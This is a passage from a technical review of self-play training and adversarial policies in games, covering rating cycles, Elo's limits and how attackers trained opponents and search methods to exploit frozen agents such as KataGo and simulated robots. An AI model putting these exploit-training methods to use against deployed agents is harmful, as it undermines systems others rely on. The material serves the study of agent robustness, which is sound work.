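Self-play also has theoretical support from idealised versions that provably reach an equilibrium. The simplest approach is to make each new policy a best response to the previous one. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis on game-playing algorithms, proves that if such a sequence ever stops changing, it has reached a Nash equilibrium. It also shows that the sequence may never stop, even in games where both players see everything. In rock-paper-scissors, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, rock replaces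 scissors, and the cycle repeats.

Fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, solves this by making each new policy a best response to the average of all earlier ones. Suppose the first policy is rock and ties go to the move chosen least often so far. The first nine policies are then rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock. A player who picks one of these nine at random plays rock 4/9 of the time, scissors 3/9 and paper 2/9. The best response to this mixture wins an average of only 1/9 of a point per round, while the best response to the latest policy, which always plays rock, wins a full point. In every two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the average approaches zero as the procedure continues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an approximation in which one network learns best responses by reinforcement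 learning and a second learns to imitate the average.

More recent theory is closer to ordinary practice. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly, can approach an equilibrium through self-play in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training rather than the last one, and to a slightly modified version of the game. Rudolph and colleagues then compared methods in more than 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to measure exploitability exactly, including forms of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. Well-tuned general-purpose methods trained in self-play were at least as hard to exploit as the specialised game-theoretic methods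 tested.

Self-play can produce policies that are hard to exploit, but the proofs assume that learning continues until it covers the whole game, and a Go program sees only a tiny fraction of the positions that can arise. Rudolph and colleagues draw a similar contrast between tiny benchmark games, where an agent revisits a handful of situations until its play is precise, and large games, where it must play well in a vast number of situations it has never visited. A practical system also departs from the idealised procedure by training mostly against recent copies of itself, computing only approximate best responses, and usually deploying the latest policy rather than an average of all its policies.

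### Cycles of strength

Even an agent that improves at every step may not be getting better overall. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain this by separating two kinds of game. Let φ(v, w) be the margin by which agent v beats agent w, for example its win probability minus one half. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f and the margin is always the difference in ratings:

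φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a transitive game, the choice of training opponent doesn't matter, because whatever raises an agent's rating helps equally against everyone. In a cyclic game, every agent's margins average out to zero over all opponents, so its wins against some are offset by losses to others.

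Suppose agent A beats agent B in 90% of games, B beats agent C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%. Each agent's rating is its average margin (win rate minus 0.5) over all three agents, itself included, which gives 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

| Pairing | Actual margin | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| B against C | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
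| C against A | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

A has the highest rating and C the lowest, yet C usually beats A. The last column shows a rock-paper-scissors cycle that the ratings don't capture.

Self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues show how this fails in the disc game, where each agent is a point (v₁, v₂) in a circle and the payoff is φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. If the circle has radius 1 and training starts with the agent at (1, 0), the best response is (0, −1), which wins by 1. The next best responses are (−1, 0) and then (0, 1), each of which beats the agent before it by 1. After these three successful rounds, the agent at (0, 1) loses by 1 to the original agent, although a training log would show only clear improvements. The equilibrium is the point at the centre, which ties with every agent, and this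 training never moves towards it.

A cycle can also go unnoticed because one of its members is missing. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that testing a finite group of agents cannot rule out a hidden cycle without further assumptions about the game, since an unseen agent might always complete one.

### Whether cycles shrink as skill rises

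*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for why Go and chess do not feel much like rock-paper-scissors. It proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that level. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in circles, and narrows towards the strongest players, where skill decides nearly everything. If this is right, self-play may get caught in these cycles early on but should escape them as the agent improves.

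Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the spinning top has a wide middle in Go by showing that the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each strategy encodes an identity number in its opening moves. Once both players have identified each other, they play out the result that a prearranged table lists for that pair. The table can make any strategy beat any other, so it can arrange them all in a cycle. These strategies are terrible at Go, so they belong in the middle of the top rather than near its tip.

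The evidence for the narrow tip is experimental. The researchers sampled about 1,000 agents for each game, mostly standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, and played them all against one another. They then computed an equilibrium mixture of the whole group. The agents in the mixture formed the first cluster, and the researchers removed them and repeated the procedure on the rest. A large cluster means that many styles at that level counter one another. In the real games they tested, clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in human chess games, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds the strongest cycles at middle ratings among human players of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

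This evidence does not include opponents trained to beat one particular strong agent. The search programs and human players in these samples were generally trying to play well against everyone, apart from some programs that tried to lose. The Go experiment also used only a 3-by-3 board. Czarnecki and colleagues mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, an agent for the video game Dota 2, and suggest that cycles may affect algorithms more than people. The opponents that Wang and colleagues trained complete such a cycle, since they beat KataGo, which beats human professionals, but lose to amateurs. The spinning top may therefore describe ordinary players accurately without showing that a strong agent is safe from unusual opponents.

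Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a higher cluster of agents does at least as well as a lower one when each cluster plays its best mixture of agents. Their result still allows an individual agent in the higher cluster to lose to one in the lower cluster.

### A self-play win rate that stayed near 50%

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) shows in a small experiment how badly self-play statistics can mislead. In the game Singh built, two agents move around a 10-by-10 grid and paint each tile they stand on. An agent can also spend a turn locking its current tile so that the opponent can never repaint it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Singh trained two agents against each other with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

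After Singh fixed several programming errors, the agent won 73.5% of games against a player that chose its moves at random, measured at episode 8,000. By episode 12,000 it won only 21.6%, fewer than it would have won by choosing its own moves at random. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout and did not reveal the decline, because two equally matched players split their games whether both are strong or both are weak.

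The end state that Singh describes as a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies cannot be one if winning is the objective. With a win scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the game is symmetric and zero-sum. Its value is therefore 0, and an equilibrium policy averages at least 0 against any opponent, including a random player. Singh's agent won 21.6% of its games against the random player and, since fewer than 2% of games end in ties, lost at least 76%, for an average score of about −0.55. The trained partner averaged roughly 0 against the same agent but could have averaged about 0.55 by switching to random moves, and in an equilibrium neither player can gain by switching policies.

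One possible defence is that the agents did not train on wins alone. Their reward was

0.1 × net tiles gained + 0.5 × new locks + 1 for a win or −1 for a loss

It is more likely that the two agents were still adapting to each other, and losing skills that neither needed against the other, than that they had settled into an equilibrium of collecting locks. Such an equilibrium is possible because a lock earns one agent 0.5 without costing the other anything, and four locks are worth as much as the difference between winning and losing. The reward is therefore not zero-sum, so an equilibrium would not guarantee good results against a random player. But a locked tile still counts towards its owner's total, so an agent with many locks should rarely lose to a random player. Singh also trained a version without the reward for winning, with some random opponents in training. It beat the random player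 87.1% of the time, which shows that the rewards for tiles and locks can teach competent play by themselves.

To remedy the collapse, Singh replaced the partner with a random player in 20% of training episodes. Over ten training runs, the win rate against the random player averaged 77.1%, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. Because the agent had trained against the random player, this figure does not show how it handles unfamiliar opponents. The evidence for the collapse comes from one run of one game, which is enough to show that such a failure can go undetected when only the self-play win rate is measured, but not how often this happens.

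### Which opponents to train against

Training against other opponents may fill gaps that self-play leaves. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) tested this in a two-player version of the card game Exploding Kittens, where a player who draws the exploding card without a way to defuse it loses. Each agent trained in a league, a pool of frozen copies of the learner and fixed opponents such as a rule-based bot and agents trained by other methods. The most useful comparison is between two training recipes, A and A-plus, which differ in one setting. In A-plus, the program chose the next opponent from the fixed ones alone at least 40% of the time. Recipe A had no such minimum, and the copies gradually came to make up most of the pool.

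The 20 strongest agents from all recipes then played one another in a playoff. They also played a random player, the rule-based bot and two large language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, which received the same information as the agents, but as text.

| | A | A-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Win rate against the rule-based bot | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Language models' win rate against the agents | 14.8% | 7.3% |
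| Average playoff rank (1 is best, 20 is worst) | 14.0 | 17.7 |

A-plus did best of the five recipes against every outside opponent, but its three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Ananda Kumar suggests that agents trained mostly against copies of themselves learn to beat opponents that play like them, which are the kind they meet in the playoff.

Two of the four outsiders, the random player and the rule-based bot, also belonged to the pool of fixed opponents, so A-plus may have beaten them more often simply because it had practised against them more. The gap is largest against the language models, which had no part in training. A-plus lost to them half as often as A did. This is the study's strongest evidence that the extra variety helped with unfamiliar opponents, although it comes from a single random seed per recipe.

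The 20 agents' ranking in the league playoff was almost no guide to their ranking against the two language models from outside the league. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 when playoff rank was based on the number of opponents beaten and −0.28 when it was based on rating. With so few agents, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

A study of Big 2, a four-player game in which everyone races to get rid of their cards, seems to point the other way. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents against their current selves, against a mixture that included earlier saved copies, or only against a hand-written bot called Smart. Each agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of a test bot. Since there are four players, an average player would win 25%. These are the win rates with PPO:

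| Training opponents | Against random bots | Against greedy bots | Against Smart bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current copies | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Current-policy self-play did best in every column, even against Smart, the third agent's only training opponent. Patwa's explanation is that a bot with fixed rules leads every game into the same narrow range of situations, while current copies improve along with the learner and keep exposing its remaining mistakes.

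Part of the gap may simply reflect the amount of training data. In current-policy self-play, the learner controlled all four seats and learned from every one, whereas against Smart it controlled only one. All agents trained for 320,000 games, so the self-play agent learned from roughly four times as many decisions. The advantage over saved copies in the last column is also small for a test of 1,000 games, at 2.9 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.2.

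The two results are compatible because Ananda Kumar added a varied set of opponents to self-play, while Patwa replaced self-play with a single bot. Training against one weak opponent leaves most of the game unexplored, so the agent loses the breadth of self-play for little benefit. Adding varied opponents exposes the agent to positions that its own copies would not create. The Big 2 runs also had only about a quarter as many games as the league runs, and Patwa notes that the variety of saved copies might improve robustness in longer training.

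Another of Patwa's experiments supports the idea that breadth matters. A small reward for keeping its choices random raised the self-play agent's win rate against Smart from 37.1% to 43.5%, and also helped against the other two bots. More random play leads to more varied positions, but Patwa points out that it also makes an agent harder to predict in a game with hidden cards. None of the opponents in either study had trained to exploit the agents, so the results show average performance against a wider range of opponents, not worst-case performance.

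### Ratings among relatives

Most game programs report their strength as an Elo rating, the system that chess uses. Each player has one number r, and the system predicts results from the difference:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means an expected score of about 91%. A single number per player can represent the transitive part of a game but not the cyclic part. In the earlier example, A beats B in 90% of games, and B beats C in 90%. Ratings that exactly fit these two results give A a 98.8% chance of beating C, but A wins only 40% of their games. Such cycles occur in real games. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites Go programs and human chess.

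In a recent measurement from Ananda Kumar's league, 15% of all possible trios among the top 20 agents beat one another in a circle, compared with the 25% expected if every match were a coin flip. Some of these cycles could be noise between nearly equal agents, but in 26 of the 190 pairs the lower-rated agent won by a statistically clear margin. Chance alone would produce about five such results even if all the agents were equally strong. The winner of the league also depended on the scoring rule. One agent came first among 50 by total games won but eighth by number of opponents beaten, because it beat weak opponents by wide margins and lost narrowly to strong ones.

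Ratings can also hide a weakness when most of an agent's opponents are related, because a rating depends on the field in which the agent earned it. For example, an agent might win 60% of its games against each of 99 related agents and lose every game to one outsider that exploits it. If it plays all 100 equally often, it wins 59.4% of its games and ranks above a rival that has no such weakness and wins 55% against everyone. If the outsider is not in the field, the weakness does not affect the rating. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* shows that Elo's prediction errors can grow quickly when someone adds near-copies of an existing agent.

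Some rating methods correct for copies. Nash averaging, which *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced, scores each agent by its expected result against an equilibrium mixture of the whole field. Adding a copy leaves the scores unchanged because the copies share one agent's weight in the mixture. In the example with A, B and C, all three get the same score because none is best. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends this protection to a wider range of games, but no rating method can account for an opponent that nobody has entered.

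KataGo's public training run is an example involving a superhuman program. Its website plots the Elo ratings of successive networks, based on about 2.14 million rating games. According to a note under the graph, the ratings may be slightly too high because KataGo networks have played only one another, and the games involve a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. Varying the networks helps with cycles among KataGo's own networks, but these have learned largely from the same pool of self-play games. If they all misjudge a certain kind of position, more games between them will not reveal it. The caveat about inflated ratings concerns average strength, and a network with an accurate average rating could still lose every game to an opponent that knows a line of play that beats it.

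Exploitability is harder to measure in larger games. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) computed it exactly for mid-sized games, where their training method lowered it by more than 15% compared with well-tuned alternatives. Exact best responses are infeasible to compute for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, so they instead report that their agent won on average against Slumbot, a strong poker program. They note that researchers commonly test agents in large games this way, against a fixed opponent not seen in training, which measures skill but not worst-case performance.

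## How an adversarial policy is trained

The attack on KataGo grew out of an experiment with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents to beat humanoid agents that another group had trained by self-play.

The robots compete in a physics simulator. In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick while the other guards the goal. Each robot observes the position and movement of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

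The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents, to avoid overfitting to the latest one. Each adversary trained with PPO for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as its victim. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games against the runner, while a normal blocker won 47%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact.

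To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by replacing the opponent's observed position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. Without seeing its opponent, the runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it.

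The harm came from the particular postures that training had found, not just from their unfamiliarity. Random movement produced activity in the victim's network that was almost as unusual as the activity the adversary produced, but opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling. They won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, where the goalkeeper can win because the kicker misses.

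The method worked less well in sumo, where an adversary that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when both players were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary is less effective when it controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes, which were 15 joint positions for the four-legged robot instead of 24. The comparison does not establish this, because a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

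### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do and what it knows. In the one Gleave and colleagues use, the adversary follows the rules of the game and affects the victim only through its own actions. Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents altered the agent's input directly, for example by changing pixels in an image. Gleave and colleagues rule this out because it is unrealistic in many settings. A pedestrian, for instance, can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to its camera image.

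Wang and colleagues adopted the same restriction for Go. They contrast their attack with another group's, which made KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board. They point out that an attacker who could dictate the victim's moves could simply make it resign.

In the robot experiments, the attacker saw only the victim's actions. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker slightly more access. It could give the victim's neural network any position and read the output, but it could not read the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. They call this gray-box access. KataGo's weights are public, so a real attacker would have information that this attack did not use.

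Both groups froze the victim. If π_v(b | s) is the probability that the victim chooses action b in state s, the adversary's action a leads to a next state s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_v(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the victim's actions and T gives the rules of the game, or the physics in the case of the robots. Nothing in this formula changes while the adversary learns, unlike in independent reinforcement learning.

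### Victim-play and the curriculum

Wang and colleagues kept most of KataGo's training method but replaced self-play with victim-play, in which the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo (the victim) and learns only from the positions where it is the adversary's turn. An agent in self-play can learn from both sides' moves because it chose them all, but in victim-play half of the moves are the victim's, and copying them would teach the adversary to play like KataGo.

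The adversary's network started with random weights. Starting from a copy of KataGo would have violated the threat model and might have produced only a slightly better KataGo. A network trained from scratch doesn't inherit KataGo's style of play, so it can more easily find unusual strategies. The adversary's network was also small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network of the time.

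An untrained adversary loses nearly every game against KataGo, so it learns little from a reward that is almost always the same. KataGo's extra training targets helped, because a network can learn to predict the score and the owner of each point even from lost games. The adversary also trained on a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early one and move to a later one when it won more than half of its games.

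The longer of two curricula had 28 stages. The adversary first faced eleven successively stronger networks without search. It then faced the strongest of them with search, starting at 2 visits per move and doubling at each stage up to 131,072. In the stages with search, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

The late stages took a lot of computing power because each game requires more as the victim searches more. Over the whole curriculum, the adversary played about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo's training required, but used about 14% as much computing power.

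### Searching with the victim's network

The adversary also uses search to look ahead. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses one network to choose moves for both sides, which suits an agent playing itself. An adversary that searched this way would model its opponent as a copy of itself and miss the mistakes it is supposed to exploit.

Adversarial tree search picks the adversary's moves with the usual formula and the adversary's own network, and uses the victim's network at the victim's turns. When it averages position values, it includes only finished games and positions where it is the adversary's turn.

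Suppose the adversary can set a trap that only one reply escapes, and the victim's policy network gives that reply a probability of 5%. A search that assumes good play finds the escape and values the trap at −1, a loss. A search that draws replies from the victim's network values it at

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9

and the adversary sets the trap.

This sampling variant is a perfect model of a victim that plays straight from its policy network, but it underestimates one that searches. If search raises the victim's chance of finding the escape to 60%, the trap is really worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, while the sampling variant still estimates 0.9. The recursive variant corrects this by running a complete search on the victim's behalf at each of the victim's turns. An intermediate variant averages the victim's policy over rotated and reflected boards, as KataGo itself does. Accuracy has a price:

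| Variant | Model of the victim's move | Approximate cost per simulated victim turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | One draw from the policy network | 1 network evaluation |
| Sampling with symmetries | One draw from a policy averaged over board orientations | Up to 8 evaluations |
| Recursive | A full search by the victim | As many visits as the victim uses |

With the recursive variant, an adversary that makes 600 visits per move against a victim that makes 4,096 would need about 2.5 million visits (600 × 4,096) for a single move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversaries with plain sampling and used the recursive variant mainly to study how much a better model helps.

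The recursive variant helps most when the adversary has trained only against victims without search. Against KataGo with 8 visits, one such adversary won 15% of games with sampling and 88% with the recursive variant. Recursion did not help the adversary from the 28-stage curriculum against victims with up to 128 visits, probably because its network had already learned from real games which traps work on a victim that searches.

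A partial simulation may be enough against stronger victims. The researchers examined five games in which the adversary was winning against KataGo at a million visits but then made a mistake. Simulating the victim with just 10 visits corrected the mistake in two games, 100 visits corrected it in three, and 100,000 corrected it in all five. They also proposed training a separate network to predict the moves of a searching victim. Using this network would take about as little compute as sampling.

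### What a win rate proves

An adversary's results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since no adversary α can do better against the victim π than the best response b(π):

value of the game − v(π, α) ≤ value of the game − v(π, b(π)) = exploitability of π

If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. When the adversary wins a share w of its games, the victim's average score is 1 − 2w, so its exploitability is at least 2w − 1. A 90% win rate therefore means the victim's exploitability is at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, apart from sampling error. A win rate of 50% or less gives no useful lower bound on exploitability, because a better attack might still exist.

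The value of the game is harder to determine in You Shall Not Pass because the runner and the blocker have different tasks. But the adversary won so much more often than the normal blocker that the runner and its training partner cannot have been in equilibrium.

Timbers and colleagues showed in 2022 how much the bound depends on the attack. They trained approximate best responses to two Go agents built like AlphaZero, again using the victim's policy network inside the search. When they trained directly against victims that used 800 simulations per move, the attacker won about 20% of games against one and 40% against the other, too few to give a useful bound. They then added a curriculum that raised the victim's simulations in steps from 1 to 800, and reported win rates of around 90%. In games with hidden cards, their algorithm also uses the victim's policy to infer which cards the victim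 is likely to hold.

Wang and colleagues split this result into a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. By the formula above, exploitability was at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 at 800 visits. The victim already had this weakness before the more successful attack revealed it. The victim was a replica of AlphaZero that never played people, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with other programs. They place it between a top-300 professional and slightly superhuman at 800 visits.

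The AlphaZero agent that lost 40% of its games to a learned response beat the other AlphaZero agent in more than three quarters of their direct matches. A developer who chose between them by match results would have picked the agent that was easier to exploit at that stage of the attack.

In games small enough to solve, researchers can compare the learned responses with the true best response. Timbers and colleagues did this in seven such games, against opponents that only roughly approximated an equilibrium. Their method earned between 94.9% and 99.9% of what an exact best response would.

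### Telling an exploit from a stronger player

A program that plays better Go than KataGo would also beat it in most games, and its win rate would give an equally valid bound. But those wins would reveal little about KataGo's particular weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary.

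Overall strength cannot explain such a cycle, because a single rating per player cannot represent it. In Go, the baseline is a human amateur. A novice on the research team beat the adversaries, and one adversary played the public on a Go server for a month and reached about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

These games are an imperfect test of the adversaries' general strength, because the adversaries' search still modeled the opponent as KataGo and so predicted that human players would make KataGo's mistakes. An accurate model of people might have helped somewhat, but Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have changed the results, because the adversaries transferred poorly even between different KataGo networks.

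Tracking an attack's compute also helps to distinguish exploits from stronger play. Otherwise, a version of KataGo that trained for longer or searched more deeply could count as an attack on KataGo.

### Searching for positions instead of opponents

An adversarial policy has to steer each game from the normal starting position to one that the victim misplays. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called MADRID in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* that skips the steering and searches directly for such positions. They tested it on TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days and was the best at a computer version of eleven-a-side football.

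A position in MADRID consists of the coordinates of the ball and of 20 players, leaving out the goalkeepers. The method also needs reference policies to compare with TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple bots that come with the game. The search repeats a short cycle:

1. Take a stored position and its reference policy, and move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
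2. Let the reference policy play one team from there against TiZero, for 128 time steps or until someone scores.
3. Replay the same position with TiZero in control of both teams.
4. Subtract the result of the replay from the reference policy's result, counting 1 for a goal, −1 for a goal conceded and 0 for neither. Average this over four repetitions.
5. Store the new position if its score is higher than that of the current one for the same reference policy and the same part of the pitch.

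The score estimates TiZero's regret, which is how much better the team could have done with another policy. Like an adversary's win rate, it is a lower bound in principle, since the ideal policy might do better than any of the 51 policies. The search keeps a separate record for each of the pitch's 160 sections, so it has to find varied failures instead of many copies of the worst one.

In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot at its own goal, and failed to tackle opponents who moved slowly with the ball. MADRID selected these positions for their high scores, so the 90% doesn't measure TiZero's play in general. In random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. Each score was an average over four games, so selecting the highest scores also favours positions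 where the reference policy was lucky.

MADRID doesn't train an attacker or need access to the victim network's internals, and developers can inspect the resulting map of errors directly. But it can place the players anywhere, so a position it finds may never arise in a real match. An adversarial policy has to play from the start of the game, so each of its wins shows that a legal opponent can reach the victim's weakness.

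### Whether a frozen victim makes the test unfair

A Go player might object that nobody could do well under these conditions, because the adversary practised for a million games against opponents that never learned from losing. A human champion would change their play after losing twice to the same trick.

An equilibrium policy, however, does not have to adapt to avoid losing on average. Even after a million practice games, nobody could win on average against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random in rock-paper-scissors. The same is true of perfect play in Go when the players alternate colours. A frozen program that loses most of its games therefore has a real weakness, however long the attacker took to find it. But these experiments cannot show that KataGo is easier to exploit than a human champion, because nobody can play a million games against a champion while keeping the champion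 from learning.

These conditions are also realistic for many programs. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so further training does not introduce new faults. Anyone who can download a program can practise against it without limit, and people on Go servers already play the same bots repeatedly and adjust their strategy.

Timbers and colleagues concede that the worst case may matter less when outsiders have little access to an agent. But limited access gives less protection if an attack developed against one program also works on another. The adversary trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. However, a Go expert on the team that trained the adversary learned its strategy from its game records and used it to beat several programs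 without a computer's help.

Another response to the objection is to let the victim learn from its losses. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents largely prevented this, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half. When the researchers froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had.

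The new adversaries won differently, by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining had removed the original confusion, and that more rounds might protect against a wider range of attacks. The KataGo researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes new adversaries that also beat defended Go programs. In all these experiments, the victim stopped learning before the next attack began, so the results do not show how an agent would fare if it and the attacker trained at the same time.

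## The attacks on KataGo and how well they worked

In a 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating at the time. Since December 2022, KataGo has trained on some of the positions that beat it, so the win rates here apply to an earlier version. The researchers first trained an adversary that won because KataGo ended its games too early. They then blocked that weakness with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which won by capturing very large chains of stones.

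### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games, or 99.9%. It trained for about 92,000 games, which took the equivalent of 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures a territory in one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead, and KataGo would win easily. But KataGo passes while the stones are still on the board, the adversary passes in reply, and the game ends. Under the version of the Tromp-Taylor rules used in these games, the adversary gets the points in its corner, where KataGo has no stones. KataGo gets nothing for the empty points in its much larger area, because the adversary's stones are still there.

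In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times and won the other three. Even after its last move, when the adversary could win by passing, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and predicted an average lead of 134.5 points. It then lost by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, and it won 98.8%, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions.

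Much simpler programs could exploit the same weakness. One that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. An older KataGo network lost every game to a program that played random moves until KataGo had passed and a second pass would win. These simple programs usually won by less than komi, the bonus points given to White, whereas the trained adversary won with both colours and often by more than 50 points.

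### Whether the pass attack is a technicality

Many Go players would say that KataGo had really won these games, since a human in its place might well pass too.

Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under the rules it was set to play by. KataGo trains on many sets of rules and receives the current set as an input, so it should adapt its play to them. The researchers had also switched off its optional features for human-style scoring. KataGo's predictions support this answer. If it had passed only to follow etiquette, it would still have predicted the score correctly, but it predicted a huge win when it was one pass away from defeat.

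The objection does limit what the attack shows about KataGo's skill at Go. KataGo's developer estimated that games under these exact rules made up a few percent of its training data, or 10% to 20% counting close variants. The mistake also disappears with very little search. When the search considers a pass followed by a pass in reply, the game ends, and the search uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. The adversary could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64, so the pass attack never beat KataGo at a superhuman level.

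The researchers' patch prevents KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves are inside territory that the opponent could never take. In a new test, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch made KataGo slightly weaker. Against the unpatched version, the patched one won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whichever side moves first loses stones, so both should leave it alone. In one example, the unpatched program passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched program has to play into the standoff and loses by 25.5. An adversary that began its training as a copy of an early KataGo network learned to set up such standoffs repeatedly, which beat the patched program but not the unpatched one.

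### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched program, using the 28-stage curriculum. This one wins by capturing a cyclic group, a chain of KataGo's stones that closes into a ring. An expert player on the team annotated a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

1. **Opening.** The adversary plays poor moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%.
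2. **Inner group.** At move 20, the adversary starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it stays near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.
3. **Ring.** KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join up into a closed loop.
4. **Second encirclement.** From move 74, the adversary begins to surround the ring from outside, which takes more than 100 moves.
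5. **Capture.** At move 189, the adversary closes the last way out. Play goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot recover.

Enemy stones now lie both inside and outside the ring. The ring has neither two eyes nor a connection to a safe group, so the adversary can fill its liberties and capture the entire chain. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found.

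In most games, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the end, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change much more gradually and are less confident.

Earlier in training, the adversary used a related trick. After about 220 million steps, it was beating KataGo without search by letting KataGo build one enormous chain with few liberties and leaving many single stones around the chain in atari. KataGo would then fill one of the chain's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and the adversary captured everything. This almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings, but it began to win consistently against deep search only towards the end of its 545 million steps, when its traps took more moves to close.

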